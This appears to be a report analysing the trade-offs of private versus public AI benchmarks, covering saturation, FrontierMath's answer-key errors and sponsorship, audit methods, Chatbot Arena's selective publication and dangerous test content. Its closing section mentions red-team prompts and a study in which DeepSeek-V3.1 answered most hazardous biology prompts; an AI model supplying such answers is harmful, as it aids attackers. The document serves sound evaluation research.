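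New questions of the same kinds are therefore not enough to stop a developer from specialising. The evaluator has to find what the test doesn't cover, for example from reports of failures in use or audits of its coverage. This can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

These results raise a problem for the earlier proposal by Truong and colleagues to publish a test's design and withhold its content, because a description detailed enough for outsiders to judge the test also helps developers to specialise. A holder could publish the test's general aim and the evidence that it works, but keep the next round's mix of tasks secret. Specialising matters less if the test covers a danger well, because a developer that trains for it is then doing what the evaluator wants.

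### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for a difference between public and private tests in practice. They studied saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models from one another, across 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they calculated an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

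Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the estimated uncertainty in the difference between them. An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. On MATH-500, for example, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, with an estimated uncertainty of 3.4 points. That gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test, had a gap of 11.4 points and an index of 0.22.

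Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. They found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, either directly or after accounting for other properties. In conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) write that private test sets give no protection "once distributional characteristics become known". This fits the argument about specialising, but the researchers did not measure how much developers knew about each test.

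The finding is weak evidence against secrecy because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would have been hard to distinguish from luck, since four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would have about a 6% chance of the same result.

Saturation also differs from contamination, since a test can saturate because models have mastered its subject, and a leaked test can still separate models if only some developers have trained on it. Holders keep tests private mainly to prevent training on the test from inflating scores, and Akhtar and colleagues did not check whether it had. A saturated safety test can still be useful. A refusal test that every leading model passes can't rank them, but it can serve as a minimum standard for the next model.

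Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. The share of saturated tests rose from 42.9% among those released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses SE, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. If MATH-500 had ten times as many questions and the same top scores, its index would be 0.76 instead of 0.92.

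The number of tests counted as saturated also depends on how the researchers estimated uncertainty. They replaced the number of items in the usual formula with its square root, to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be only 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band on their five-band scale from very low to very high saturation. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their claim that nearly half the tests are saturated.

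One of the most saturated tests by this measure was LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to prevent contamination. It had an index of 0.99, although the best models scored only about 79%. Fresh questions can keep a test unseen without making the differences between the leading models any clearer. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, but their questions are among the most expensive to replace each time they are exposed.

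## Can anyone check results from a test they cannot see?

When a test is private, outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. Someone who doubts a score might want to rerun the test, look for faulty items, or judge whether the test measures what it is meant to. These checks need different information, so secrecy hinders some more than others.

To reproduce a score, a checker needs the test items, the scoring software and the settings under which the model ran. Having the items is not always enough, as Epoch AI found with its mathematics test, FrontierMath. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model in December 2024. The following April, Epoch's own run gave about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and the set of problems had changed between the two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may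 have used more computing power or better supporting software. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* about the scores of o3 and the smaller o3-mini, an Epoch employee wrote, "We don't actually know what the higher scores mean." If the test had been public, other groups could at least have tried to reproduce those scores.

Secrecy does the most harm to the search for faulty items, because finding one usually requires reading the question and the answer key, and sometimes the scoring code, which few people can see. Judging what a test measures depends more on its design and on evidence about what its scores predict. The holder can publish both without revealing any questions, although reading the items would help.

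### The errors in FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed the 350 problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI published only 12 of them. OpenAI, which paid for the test, could see most of the rest. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate that Epoch compared to that of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the benchmark's problems. To be cautious, it allowed for a true error rate of 10%, and it concluded that another 20% of problems were probably too hard for current models.

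Epoch then used AI to help review the whole test. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were right and promised corrected scores once people had checked them.

Version 2 came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed from Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 12 corrected and 7 removed from Tier 4, the hardest. Together these make up 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. That is about eight times the error rate found in the second reviews, so if the subsample was representative, those reviewers caught roughly one error in eight. One plausible reason is that a reviewer who follows the author's solution to a very hard problem can repeat the author's mistake, whereas a strong model can solve the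 problem independently and compare answers.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors in FrontierMath as "small but critical". Scores were all higher on version 2, and the models ranked in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38% on those tiers in the old version.

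Those are different models, so the gap reflects both better mathematics and better marking. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, compares scores for a single model, GPT-5.5. Its Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and the article attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is barely possible. A score of 35% means 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. If none of those 17 was removed and the model also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%. Luck or different test settings probably contributed too.

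The faults also limited the highest possible score. If every fault made the grader reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old test. Problems that seemed too hard for the models may have had the wrong answer in the key.

A safety test with the same faults could be dangerous. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% on a private test of hazardous biology, and 42% of the answer key is wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 58%, and the developer would release it without the extra safeguards. The faulty key would make the model look less dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of how contamination usually affects a capability test.

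Stable rankings don't help much when a decision depends on a threshold, and correcting a test can change the rankings. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the clean version. When models get nearly everything right, many of their apparent mistakes are errors in the test, which can hide a real difference between the models.

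### Would publication have found the errors sooner?

Public tests have plenty of errors too, and some last for years. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites estimates that at least 3.3% of labels across ten standard test sets are wrong and that 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors. Researchers first published the MMLU estimate about four years after the test became public.

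Newer audits have found much higher rates. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported that 25.7% of the tasks had major problems, meaning ones that make a task unsolvable. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%). About half the problems in safety tests involved scoring, such as unreliable AI graders.

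These figures are approximate. Experts checked 56 of the major findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. In a separate comparison, the agent missed 7 of 21 faults that the maintainers of a public programming test had already decided to fix.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers. They examined 152 apparent model errors on three tests drawn from public sources and found the model at fault in only four. Corrections also raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam from 47% to 79%. Most of that exam has been public since early 2025.

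One of FrontierMath's 12 public sample problems contained a wording mistake, and several models had been correctly answering the question as written. Anyone could have reported the mistake because the problem was public, but Epoch did not fix it until January 2026, almost eleven months after the date in the public set's name.

FrontierMath had about three times the error rate of the public mathematics tests in the AI audit, but its problems are also much harder to check, so we can infer little from the difference about the effect of secrecy. Publishing the problems might have exposed some errors sooner, but I doubt people would have found most of them until models became good enough to solve the problems, which is when Epoch found them.

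Publication's clearer advantage is that outsiders can expose faults without the holder's cooperation. Epoch chose to announce its 42% figure, but a less candid holder could have corrected the answers quietly or left them wrong. Outsiders still can't verify most of Epoch's corrections.

An AI-assisted audit is cheap enough for almost any holder. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost under $15, or about $105 for 350 tasks at the same rate, though experts must still review the findings. But using a commercial model sends the test items to its developer. For *Jais 3*, the auditors gave models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each suspect question together with its official answer. Doing that with a private test would give those companies the answers too. A holder can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines.

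### Publishing the design and keeping the questions

Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design while withholding its content. Outsiders could then see, for instance, that a supposed test of general intelligence consists mostly of programming. The researchers acknowledge that advocates of full openness would instead handle contamination by continually adding items, and that advocates of full secrecy care more about uncontaminated scores than about whether others can reproduce them.

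The proposal's main precedent is the SAT, which outsiders can judge by how well its scores predict college grades, without seeing a live question. Safety tests rarely have a comparable outcome to check scores against. For a hazardous-biology test, the closest equivalent might be a study of whether people with access to a high-scoring model do laboratory tasks better than people without it. Without such a study, outsiders who read the test's published design mainly learn what its makers intended.

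FrontierMath also shows that publishing a test's design is not a reliable way to catch faulty items. Epoch had published its review process, prompt, code and sample problems with complete logs, but none of this revealed that two in five problems needed correction or removal.

The proposal is unclear about whether scoring should be private. Truong and colleagues count the rule for marking answers and the method of adding up scores as private content, yet they also want the public design to include scoring criteria and an explanation of how scores are derived. They worry that developers would game a known formula, and point to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the best. But requiring developers to disclose every version they test would address this selective publication more directly than keeping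 the formula secret.

Test owners have good reason to publish their scoring code whenever it doesn't contain the answers. On two of the physics tests, most of the apparent model errors came from rule-based graders that rejected correct answers. Outsiders could find such faults by running the code on their own examples.

### New York's truth-in-testing law

New York went further with human exams, requiring testers to release questions after use. Its Standardized Testing Act of 1979 covered admissions tests such as the SAT. Testing companies had to file their studies of the tests with the state. Soon after announcing scores, they also had to file the scored questions and correct answers, and test takers could request copies. Unscored questions, which testers use to try out new material or compare scores between years, could stay secret.

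Wider disclosure soon uncovered mistakes. In 1981 a Florida student showed that the official answer to a geometry question about two pyramids on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, was wrong. The correction raised the scores of about 240,000 students.

The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the medical admissions test MCAT, sued to stop the disclosure law from applying to it. It reused MCAT questions and argued that forced disclosure would destroy their value and violate its copyright. A federal district court agreed, but an appeals court reversed that judgment in *AAMC v. Cuomo* (1991). The case depended on whether disclosure was fair use, and the relevant facts, including the harm to the market for the test, were in dispute. The appeals court sent the case back without settling the question.

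A law forcing AI evaluators to release the test questions they have used would probably face the same dispute. Its effect would depend on how much they rely on reusing questions and whether the law let them withhold some, as New York's did.

### Samples, hashes and outside auditors

Holders can offer partial checks without releasing the whole test. The simplest is to publish sample items, but a holder may choose its best ones, and small samples reveal little about the rest. If 12 randomly chosen items had no faults, as many as 22% of the items in a large test could still plausibly be faulty (the 95% upper bound). With 50 faultless items, that bound would be about 6%. An outsider should choose the sample at random, after the holder has fixed the full set of items.

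A cryptographic hash can prove that a withheld test set has not changed since testing began. The hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. The holder publishes the hash before testing any models. When it later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

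If a question is short enough to guess, an attacker could hash likely versions until one matched the published hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this. Hashing each item separately lets the holder release some items for checking while keeping the rest secret.

An outside auditor can judge the quality of the test items, which a hash can't show, by reading them under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can also use the hashes to confirm that these are the items in the official test, and rescore a sample of stored replies. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is an improvement only if the holder cannot choose a friendly auditor or suppress the findings.

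People can find some faults in a test without reading its questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If the best models fail an item that weaker ones get right, its answer key may be wrong. Land's method flagged items on this basis, and 81% of them were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

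A holder could publish a table showing which models got each numbered item right and let outsiders run this analysis. The benchmarks in the study used multiple-choice questions or preferences between answers, so the method may work less well on open-ended tasks. The table would also help developers cheat, because a developer that had logged the questions would learn which of its model's answers were correct. Giving the table to an auditor or delaying its release would be safer.

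### Releasing questions after use

A holder can also retire items on a schedule and publish them. Suppose it tests models every January and July with 200 items. Fifty stay in every test and are never released. The other 150 come in batches of 75, and the holder uses each batch after the first in two rounds before publishing it.

| Round | Permanent items | Batches in use | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
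| January 2027 | 50 | A and B | A |
| July 2027 | 50 | B and C | B |
| January 2028 | 50 | C and D | C |

The holder needs 75 new items every six months. After the third round, it has written 350 items, as many as the original FrontierMath had, and published 225 of them. For a model that gets half the items right, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Outsiders would first see a faulty item in batch C about seven months after it began to affect scores. If they found 10 faults among the 75 items, the error rate for items written in the same way would probably lie between 7% and 23%, which is also some evidence about the items still in use. The holder could then correct the old scores if it had kept the models' replies. Epoch did this when it found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem, but it had to run the models again when the fault was in the question itself.

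The permanent items make rounds comparable. If a model's score drops on the new batch but not on the permanent items, the new batch is probably harder. Developers' servers have also received the permanent items most often, so a model that scores much higher on them than on new items may have trained on them. With 50 permanent and 75 new items, however, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 9 points, so only a very large gap would be convincing.

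Publishing old batches also gives developers practice material, so each release may make the remaining secret items less useful as a test. And if an item contains dangerous information, waiting a year to release it would not make it safer.

### The sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional "LLM Olympiad" in which every task is new. Organisers would publish a syllabus covering the rules, scoring and computing limits, but keep even the types of task secret. Developers would have to commit to one version of their model before anyone ran a task on it. The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, run all the models with the same software, and then release the tasks and code. Task writers could not enter models in the same round unless strict rules kept them away from the sealed material.

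If the organisers found a scoring bug during the event, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. Faults found after the release would still embarrass the winners, but outsiders could recalculate the results.

Because each task is used only once, it would hardly matter if a developer's server logged it. The organisers would still have to trust that the model running on that server was the version its developer had committed to. They would also need a new test for every event, and scores from different years would be hard to compare. An annual exam can't assess a model its developer wants to release next week, so safety evaluators would need another test between events.

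In a few subjects, test questions can be public because there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 unsolved mathematics problems for which a program checks each proof. The formal statements of the problems may contain errors, but anyone can inspect them. Few safety tests have answers that a program can verify so completely.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

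The AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, recommends openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?* Evaluators should state the purpose of the test, how they calculated the score, which version of the model they tested and with what settings, the limits of the result, and any relationship with the developer. If another AI model graded the answers, they should give that model's version and the instructions it was given.

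The network advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, attack methods that would help malicious users, and enough of each test set to guard against contamination. It considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping the held-out part. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps provide invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more detail than the public.

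The network also wants almost every score to come with a confidence interval. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for errors in the answer key. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 38% on the old Tiers 1–3, with a margin of 3 points, even though about 43% of the problems in those tiers needed correction or removal.

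Evaluators could also report an estimated share of faulty items, which the guidance does not request. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as Epoch's early figure of 1 in 20 was. Readers would therefore also need to know how the reviewers reached the estimate, especially whether they solved the problems themselves or only read the official solutions.

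## What goes wrong when the owner has a stake in the scores?

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not tell the public that OpenAI had paid for the test. Its contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, which OpenAI had not yet given. A developer that owns a test gets several such chances to influence what people learn about its models. Showing that a chance existed is usually much easier than showing that the developer used it to distort a score.

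### The FrontierMath contract

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

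The right to publish is an important protection because it prevents OpenAI from suppressing a bad score. But the restriction on sharing means OpenAI could refuse to let a second evaluator check Epoch's results on the full test, though this doesn't show that it ever has.

Epoch asked to name its sponsor before the November launch. It received permission shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a footnote to its paper, but did not explain until January that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

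More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, but many never learned even that. This was a harm even if every score was correct, because a mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI had no chance to do so.

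OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, as Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged in a statement quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The promise also didn't rule out other uses. A developer can run each experimental model on a test and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on the questions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders have no way to check this.

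They also couldn't check the o3 score when OpenAI announced it, because OpenAI had run the test itself and Epoch had not finished the held-out set. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it yet. Epoch's much lower score the following April didn't show whether the first was accurate, because Epoch tested the released version of o3. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised that version for cost and practical use. BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's research chief as saying at the December launch that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

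The smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems when told to use a programming tool, while Epoch's run gave 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI's run used 180 problems and Epoch's used a different set of 290, so both figures could be accurate. But OpenAI could choose its own settings and announce the result on launch day, while its rivals had to rely on Epoch's run.

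Epoch AI has since changed its policy. It promised to tell contributors and the public from the start who sponsors a test and who can access its data. It also committed to keeping ownership of future tests and giving AI companies equal access, either by publishing the test or by charging any company a fee to use it. It conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". The new policy doesn't alter the old contract, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected version of FrontierMath.

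Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside much larger philanthropic grants. It also discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. One of the paid jobs gives mild reassurance about Epoch's independence. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, without a confidentiality agreement, and Epoch published a score of 2% on the hardest tier. That score may have been too low, since connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems and Epoch generally marked those wrong.

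### Using hidden problems to look for an unfair advantage

If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on equally hard problems it couldn't see. Evaluators can make the two sets about equally hard by choosing the hidden problems at random. According to Montti, Glazer said Epoch was choosing the original held-out set this way.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, gives a cleaner comparison than the rest. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five from the 20 that OpenAI could not see and three from the 28 that it could. Training on the visible problems would have tended to produce the opposite pattern, so this result gives no sign of inflation.

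It doesn't rule out inflation either, because the model solved only eight problems. If those eight had fallen at random among the 48 problems, five or more would have been in the hidden part about 18% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates runs from 37 percentage points in favour of the hidden problems to 7 points in favour of the visible ones. A 7-point advantage would be large for a model that solved 17% of the problems overall.

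Epoch has reported the same comparison for two later models.

| Model | Part of the test | Solved, solutions visible to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

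Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. That is fair, but the model scored so much higher on the hidden problems than on the visible ones that the gap is itself a problem. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The hidden problems may be easier for AI models or have fewer mistakes in their answer keys, and either could mask a moderate advantage on the visible ones. The three Tier 4 results are also far from independent, since they come from successive models by one company on the same problems.

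Models from companies that saw neither part could show how much easier the hidden problems are. The sponsor's advantage would then be

(V − H) for the sponsor's models − (V − H) for other companies' models

where V is the score on the visible problems and H the score on the hidden ones. Suppose other companies' models averaged 25% on the visible problems and 60% on the hidden ones, while the sponsor's scored 40% and 60%. The sponsor's models would have an unexplained advantage of 15 points, even though they did worse on the problems the sponsor had seen. Epoch's reports on these three models do not give the split for competitors.

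On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems, as one would expect if training had inflated the score. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the others. OpenAI also has the questions for all 290 problems in these tiers. If it had written its own solutions to the held-out problems and trained on them, this comparison would not reveal the resulting inflation.

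FrontierMath is too small to give a much better answer. For a model that solves about half the problems, an evaluator would need nearly 400 problems in each part to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage. Even a large hidden part would not reveal some kinds of advantage. If training on the visible questions also raised scores on the hidden ones, as it did in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, a sponsor's model could do equally well on both parts and still be worse at mathematics than its scores suggest.

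### Ranking your own customers

A company can have a stake in the scores without building a model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises two worries about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models on private tests. First, such a company has a commercial reason to design tests that favor its customers. Second, even if everyone acts in good faith, annotators who write a developer's training data and later judge its model may prefer that model because it has learned to write as they do.

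Bansal and Maini tested the second worry by using GPT-4o in place of one data company's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two new models' replies to 805 other questions.

GPT-4o was almost evenly split, preferring the model trained on its own answers by 407 to 396. Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers by 489 to 314. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by 44 points on the Elo scale, where a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of the time.

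The researchers calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. The difference comes from dividing the same gap of 93 votes (407 − 314 and 489 − 396) by different totals, although the researchers suggest it may reflect how the two judges work. Each judge rated the model trained on its own answers more favorably than the other judge did, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased because nobody independently established which model was better. Human annotators may also differ less in their tastes than these two AI models do.

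Bansal and Maini's main example is Scale AI. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company promised rankings based on private datasets "that can't be gamed". *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reports that SEAL covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI at launch. At least three of those companies have been Scale's customers, so Scale has a conflict of interest. The annotators' tastes matter more on its instruction-following tests, where people can reasonably disagree about how well a reply follows detailed instructions, than on its school mathematics tests, where each problem has one right answer.

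Scale paid for the leaderboards itself and took precautions against leaks. Developers could log the prompts when their models are tested, so by default Scale ranks a model only if its developer has not had a model tested on the same prompts before. It greys out any exceptions and notes the risk. These rules protect the prompts from developers but don't address Scale's own interests or its annotators' preferences. Outside review could help with both, and Scale said at launch that it planned to arrange some.

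The conflict grew in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale. The stake carries no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's AI effort. His interim successor, Jason Droege, said Scale would treat Meta like any other customer, with no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Scale lost notable customers in the following months, OODAloop notes. Those customers may have worried more about Meta learning what was in their training data than about the rankings.

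None of this shows that Scale has favoured a customer or Meta. Bansal and Maini did not examine its actual rankings. Someone could compare how Meta's models did on SEAL and on other organisations' tests, before and after the investment. A rise on SEAL alone would be suspicious, but Meta's models might have improved at whatever SEAL measures, and outsiders who can't read the prompts would struggle to tell real improvement from favouritism.

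Scale also has reasons not to flatter its customers' models. A ranking that buyers distrust is worth little, and a company that sells training data may benefit from showing customers what their models still can't do. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties, and suggest internal barriers like those between divisions of financial firms. A statement would let readers discount a score. Using different annotators for training and testing would address the second worry more directly.

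Scale has since added SEAL Showdown, a ranking that relies less on paid experts. Launched in September 2025, it uses votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Public votes can be distorted in a different way.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes between pairs of anonymous models into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It counted 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. This was the most from any developer, followed by Google with 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

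As with repeated runs of a fixed test, publishing only the best of many ratings overstates how good that version is. For N versions with estimated ratings r₁ to r_N, drawn from the same distribution,

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r₁]

where E means the average over many repetitions. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a margin of error of 20 points either way, luck alone would put the best about 20 points above its true level.

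Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. It points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the site had not claimed that one was better. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer allowed to keep the higher rating benefits from chance differences like this one.

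LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. The paper reports that testing 10 versions raised the best simulated rating by about 100 points, but elsewhere that testing 20 raised it by about 50. The researchers also chose how much the simulated models varied, which largely determines how large the effect is. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release.

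The operators also argue that the site should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the developer then releases that model. Meta may not have done so with Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place in April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version on the Arena was apparently "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users. A rating misleads the public if it was earned by a different model from the one released, no matter how many votes it is based on.

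The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, the AI developer that employs many of the paper's authors. The paper discloses that Cohere's models compete on the site, so LMArena's critics also have a stake in the rankings.

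Developers with more models on the site also collect more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. The experiment shows that Arena data can help on similar questions, but it doesn't measure how much the data raised any company's rating on the Arena itself.

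LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the luck. But the public still wouldn't know how the other versions scored, which the software developer Simon Willison considered the paper's most interesting point. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

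The same problem would be worse on a private safety test with a few hundred fixed items. A developer could test 27 versions and show a regulator only the safest-looking result, and no new votes would come in to correct it.

### The case for developers as sponsors

Developers also need tests that their models haven't trained on. If OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, it would lose a good way to tell whether its next model was better at mathematics, and might spend a great deal on an idea that only seemed to work. Its researchers therefore have a strong reason to keep the test out of the training data. That reason is weaker at a launch, when a high public score brings immediate attention and the company can rely on other private tests for its own decisions.

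Sponsors also pay for work that might not otherwise happen. Epoch approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided technical expertise as well as money. OpenAI also paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, the year Epoch corrected the test. Barring developers from sponsoring tests would remove the conflict of interest, but some tests would not get made.

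This defence is less convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the developer wants to know the truth privately but would usually prefer a low public score. It could get one without training on the items, by giving the model less computing power or weaker tools, or by commissioning a test that left out the model's most worrying skills. OpenAI's in-house FrontierMath scores were two and a half to three times Epoch's, and differences in testing conditions may explain much of that gap. On a biology test, a developer could similarly choose conditions that make a model look harmless.

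Allowing an independent evaluator to publish scores without the owner's consent is a partial remedy. Epoch had that right under the FrontierMath contract and used it to publish a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI had advertised.

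## Who should see test material that is itself dangerous?

Even an owner with no stake in the scores would have a reason to keep some tests secret, because the items could help someone cause harm. That reason applies even if no developer will ever train on the test, and the potential for harm makes leaks more serious. Replacing a leaked item is enough when it is a mathematics problem, but it doesn't stop people from misusing an answer about a pathogen that they have already read.

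### What is dangerous in a test

The most dangerous part of a capability test is usually the answer key. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures whether models can help troubleshoot dual-use laboratory methods, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. A good answer key for such a test is therefore a collection of expert advice on making those methods work.

Red-team prompts rarely come with answers, but a prompt that draws harmful output from one model may work on another. The scoring rules can be dangerous too. GuidedBench, a gated red-team dataset, pairs each question with guidelines on what a successful reply should contain, according to Hugging Face's *Access GuidedBench*.

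Holding back the answers helps less if a freely available model will supply them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users. The most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. The researchers checked only whether a reply contained the requested information, not whether it was correct, so the count is an upper limit on how much the model would help an attacker.

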